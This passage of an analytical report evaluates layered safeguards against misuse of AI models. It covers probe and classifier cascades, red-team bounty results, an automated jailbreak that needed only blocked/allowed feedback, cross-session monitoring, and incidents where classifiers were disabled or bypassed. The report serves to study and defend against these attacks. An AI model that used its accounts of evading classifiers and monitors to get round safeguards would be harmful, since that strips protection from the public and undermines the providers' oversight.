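Two results suggest that the probe and the external classifiers catch different attacks. First, when the attacks were ranked by how suspicious each classifier rated them, the probe's ranking agreed less with the larger external classifier's than the two external classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. Second, combining the probe with the larger external classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers, and used less computation.

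A plausible reason is that Claude has to work out what a disguised request means before answering it, and some trace of that meaning may appear in its activations. The probe could then detect that trace without decoding the request, which would partly address Ball and colleagues' concern that a small filter can't decode everything a large model can.

But the 7,000 attacks were fixed in advance, so attackers couldn't revise them after seeing how the combined classifiers responded. The researchers also chose the weights for each pair of classifiers to give the best result on the same data, although equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the larger classifier. Low overlap on existing attacks is weak evidence of how a pair would withstand an attacker who works against both classifiers at once. Anthropic argues that internal activations are much harder to manipulate than a model's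 output. Warren He and colleagues did fool a detector that examined a network's inner layers, but they had its gradients, which Claude's users don't have. Tests in which people attack the complete system are better evidence than results on a fixed set of attacks.

### How often did attackers succeed?

Anthropic tested safeguards by offering rewards of up to $35,000 to red-teamers, who attack a system at its owner's request. The red-teamers received eight forbidden questions and looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets the model to answer most forbidden questions in a domain. A language model graded each answer against a list of key details. Anthropic counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when one method got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions, with answers that scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's.

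The table gives each system's results. The third column shows how many vulnerabilities the same number of queries would have revealed at the old design's rate.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Expected at the old rate | Computation, relative to the old design | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
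| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 4.2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| First cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 10.6 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 3.7 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half the old design's, but the counts are small. If it were no better than the old design, two or fewer finds would occur by chance about one time in five. If the final system were no better, one or fewer would occur about one time in nine. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the three newer systems together, which had 8 finds where the old rate predicts 18.6. Allowing for the uncertainty in the old rate, a difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

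The figures can't show that the final system is more robust than the first cascade. At the first cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 finds on average, and would produce one or fewer nearly half the time.

These calculations treat each query as an independent trial, but one person may send thousands of queries while refining a single idea. The test conditions also changed. The old classifiers and the exchange classifier guarded different Claude models. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, showed the red-teamers sample questions with their grading criteria, and changed the rewards to favour universal jailbreaks.

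Four of the 13 methods that beat the old design got the model to answer all eight questions at the required level, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. One of the two methods that beat the exchange classifier also did this, after 100 hours of work. No red-teamer in the reward programme did this against the first cascade, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of attempts, but more determined attackers might still find one.

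Cunningham and colleagues highlight a fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% for the original 2025 system to 0.05% for the final one, which they measured on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. But when they rebuilt the old design for their comparison, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, so most of the fall can't come from the new architecture. The final system also refused slightly more than the exchange classifier and the first cascade. Its clearest advantage is that it uses less computation, which makes it practical to screen every conversation.

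### Did automated attacks do better?

In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that an automated attack had got past two deployed classifiers using only feedback on whether the service blocked each input. The attack took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's classifier, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's classifier for GPT-5. *STACK* (McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), a study of pipelines that combine several filters, likewise found that adding layers doesn't by itself stop an attacker who adapts to them.

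The low price does not include most of the work behind the attack, which took the institute months to develop. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added specific countermeasures. The institute describes the Anthropic system it attacked as having withstood more than 3,700 hours of human attacks, so it appears to have been an earlier system than the final one above.

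The test accounts were also exempt from bans. Suppose an ordinary service flagged one query in ten and closed each account after ten flags. By the earlier formula for bans, 660,000 queries would use up 6,600 accounts, which at $5 each would cost $33,000, a hundred times as much as the queries. An attacker could probably reduce the number of flags, but the example shows how much of the protection can come from outside the classifier.

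### What can a provider see across many requests?

UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone would stop such probing and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions. This is the same idea as a stateful defence for images, and it requires the provider to keep records. Anthropic gives the example of someone who rewords the same prompt hundreds of times until a version gets through, which is hard to notice from any single request.

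Starting with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic kept conversations for 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, and that some of it comes from stolen customer credentials. Banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses objected to the storage. Anthropic's solution lets them keep the records in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's automated systems check a moving window of recent traffic and send any warnings to the customer. The solution entered public beta in November 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*).

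Keeping each customer's records separate protects privacy, but it may make it harder to connect requests that an attacker spreads over several customers. Sun and colleagues showed that even an ideal filter is less effective when it can't identify which accounts belong together.

Reviewing so many conversations also takes a lot of computation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce it by having Claude assess each conversation right after replying. The model has already processed the text, so the assessment adds only a short instruction and a few tokens of output. At a 1% false positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of those it labeled high priority. The method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

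A false positive rate of 1% is too high for automatic blocking. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a million conversations would contain 100 harmful ones. The method would flag 78 of these along with about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. Claude therefore also gives each conversation a priority score for human review. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, which can itself be wrong. A prompt that misleads Claude during the conversation might also mislead it when it assesses the conversation.

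### How strictly should a provider treat each user?

A provider can make probing harder by treating suspicious accounts more strictly. Anthropic may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly break its rules. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

Account bans also affect honest users. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans and lifted the ban in 1,700 cases, or about 3%. This figure doesn't measure the share of bans that were wrongful, because many people don't appeal and a failed appeal doesn't prove that the ban was right.

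Under verified access, the provider relaxes the filters for people it trusts. Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, and it went only to selected partners. Anthropic continued this arrangement in September with Mythos 5.1, which it offers directly only to vetted people and organisations. According to its system card, the developer's report on the model's abilities and risks, Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Fable 5.1, the public version, has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

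Verifying users is useful because the same request can be harmless or dangerous depending on who makes it. A request for help breaking into a system, for example, could come from a security professional who has the owner's permission or from a criminal. Anthropic has Fable 5 block such requests for everyone until Anthropic can better restrict access to people it knows are legitimate.

Fable 5's classifiers also have what Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". They block many requests that are probably harmless, which moves the decision boundary away from the dangerous ones, so a small success against the classifier gets an attacker only into the margin. The margin serves a similar purpose to a certified radius, but without a proof of how far an attacker can go.

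The margin was wide enough to annoy many users at launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model. According to early company figures in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions had no such switch. Users could still have had one in nearly 5% of sessions, far more than a refusal rate of 0.05% suggests, although a session can contain many requests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August but continued to bar work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic sends blocked biology requests to a less capable model, so users whose requests are wrongly blocked still get an answer.

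### How quickly can developers repair a weakness?

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

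Anthropic says that the bypass reached only routine defensive work in the safety margin, and that weaker models could find the same software flaws. The repair also made the classifier flag more harmless coding requests. The 99% figure applies to the technique in the report, so it doesn't show how well the new classifier withstands an attacker who adapts to it. In the same announcement, Anthropic said it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks, though nobody had reported a universal one for Fable 5 by then.

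Anthropic expects more jailbreaks to be found, so it has opened a reporting programme for outside researchers and proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for rating their severity. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it. A universal jailbreak that is already public would therefore get a much more urgent response than a narrow one that takes months of specialist work.

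OpenAI checks GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks that testers found in earlier models and runs automated attacks to look for new ones. It reports that the model refuses 91.5% of jailbreak requests in its cybersecurity tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 91.5% figure covers only the model's own refusals, which other safeguards back up. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once.

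Testing layers separately can show which one is blocking attacks. In 2025, OpenAI gave the UK institute access to unpublished prototypes and switched off selected safeguards so that the institute could probe the others individually. This gives testers advantages that an ordinary attacker lacks, consistent with the principle that defenders should assume the enemy knows the system.

Evidence from real misuse is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and says that sophisticated attackers continuously test its safeguards. Only one case, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Fable- or Mythos-class models. Their stronger safeguards may explain this, but Fable 5 was available for only part of the period, and the report can't include undetected misuse.

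### Do the layers fail together?

Safeguards can also fail for reasons unrelated to how well the classifiers work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such case from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and many of the companies that hired them couldn't have screened out a dangerous applicant.

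The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which switched off both blocking and logging. Because one setting could disable both layers, multiplying their miss rates would have given a badly wrong estimate of how often both would fail. Anthropic later had a model search the original transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from other deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

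In 2026, the same platforms failed again when a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, running without classifiers to block biological misuse. Anthropic closed the route the day it learned of it from an outside tip.

Cunningham and colleagues had found in their own tests that software bugs can be effective jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the whole system as well as its classifiers. Anthropic drew a similar lesson from the contractor case, saying it points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".
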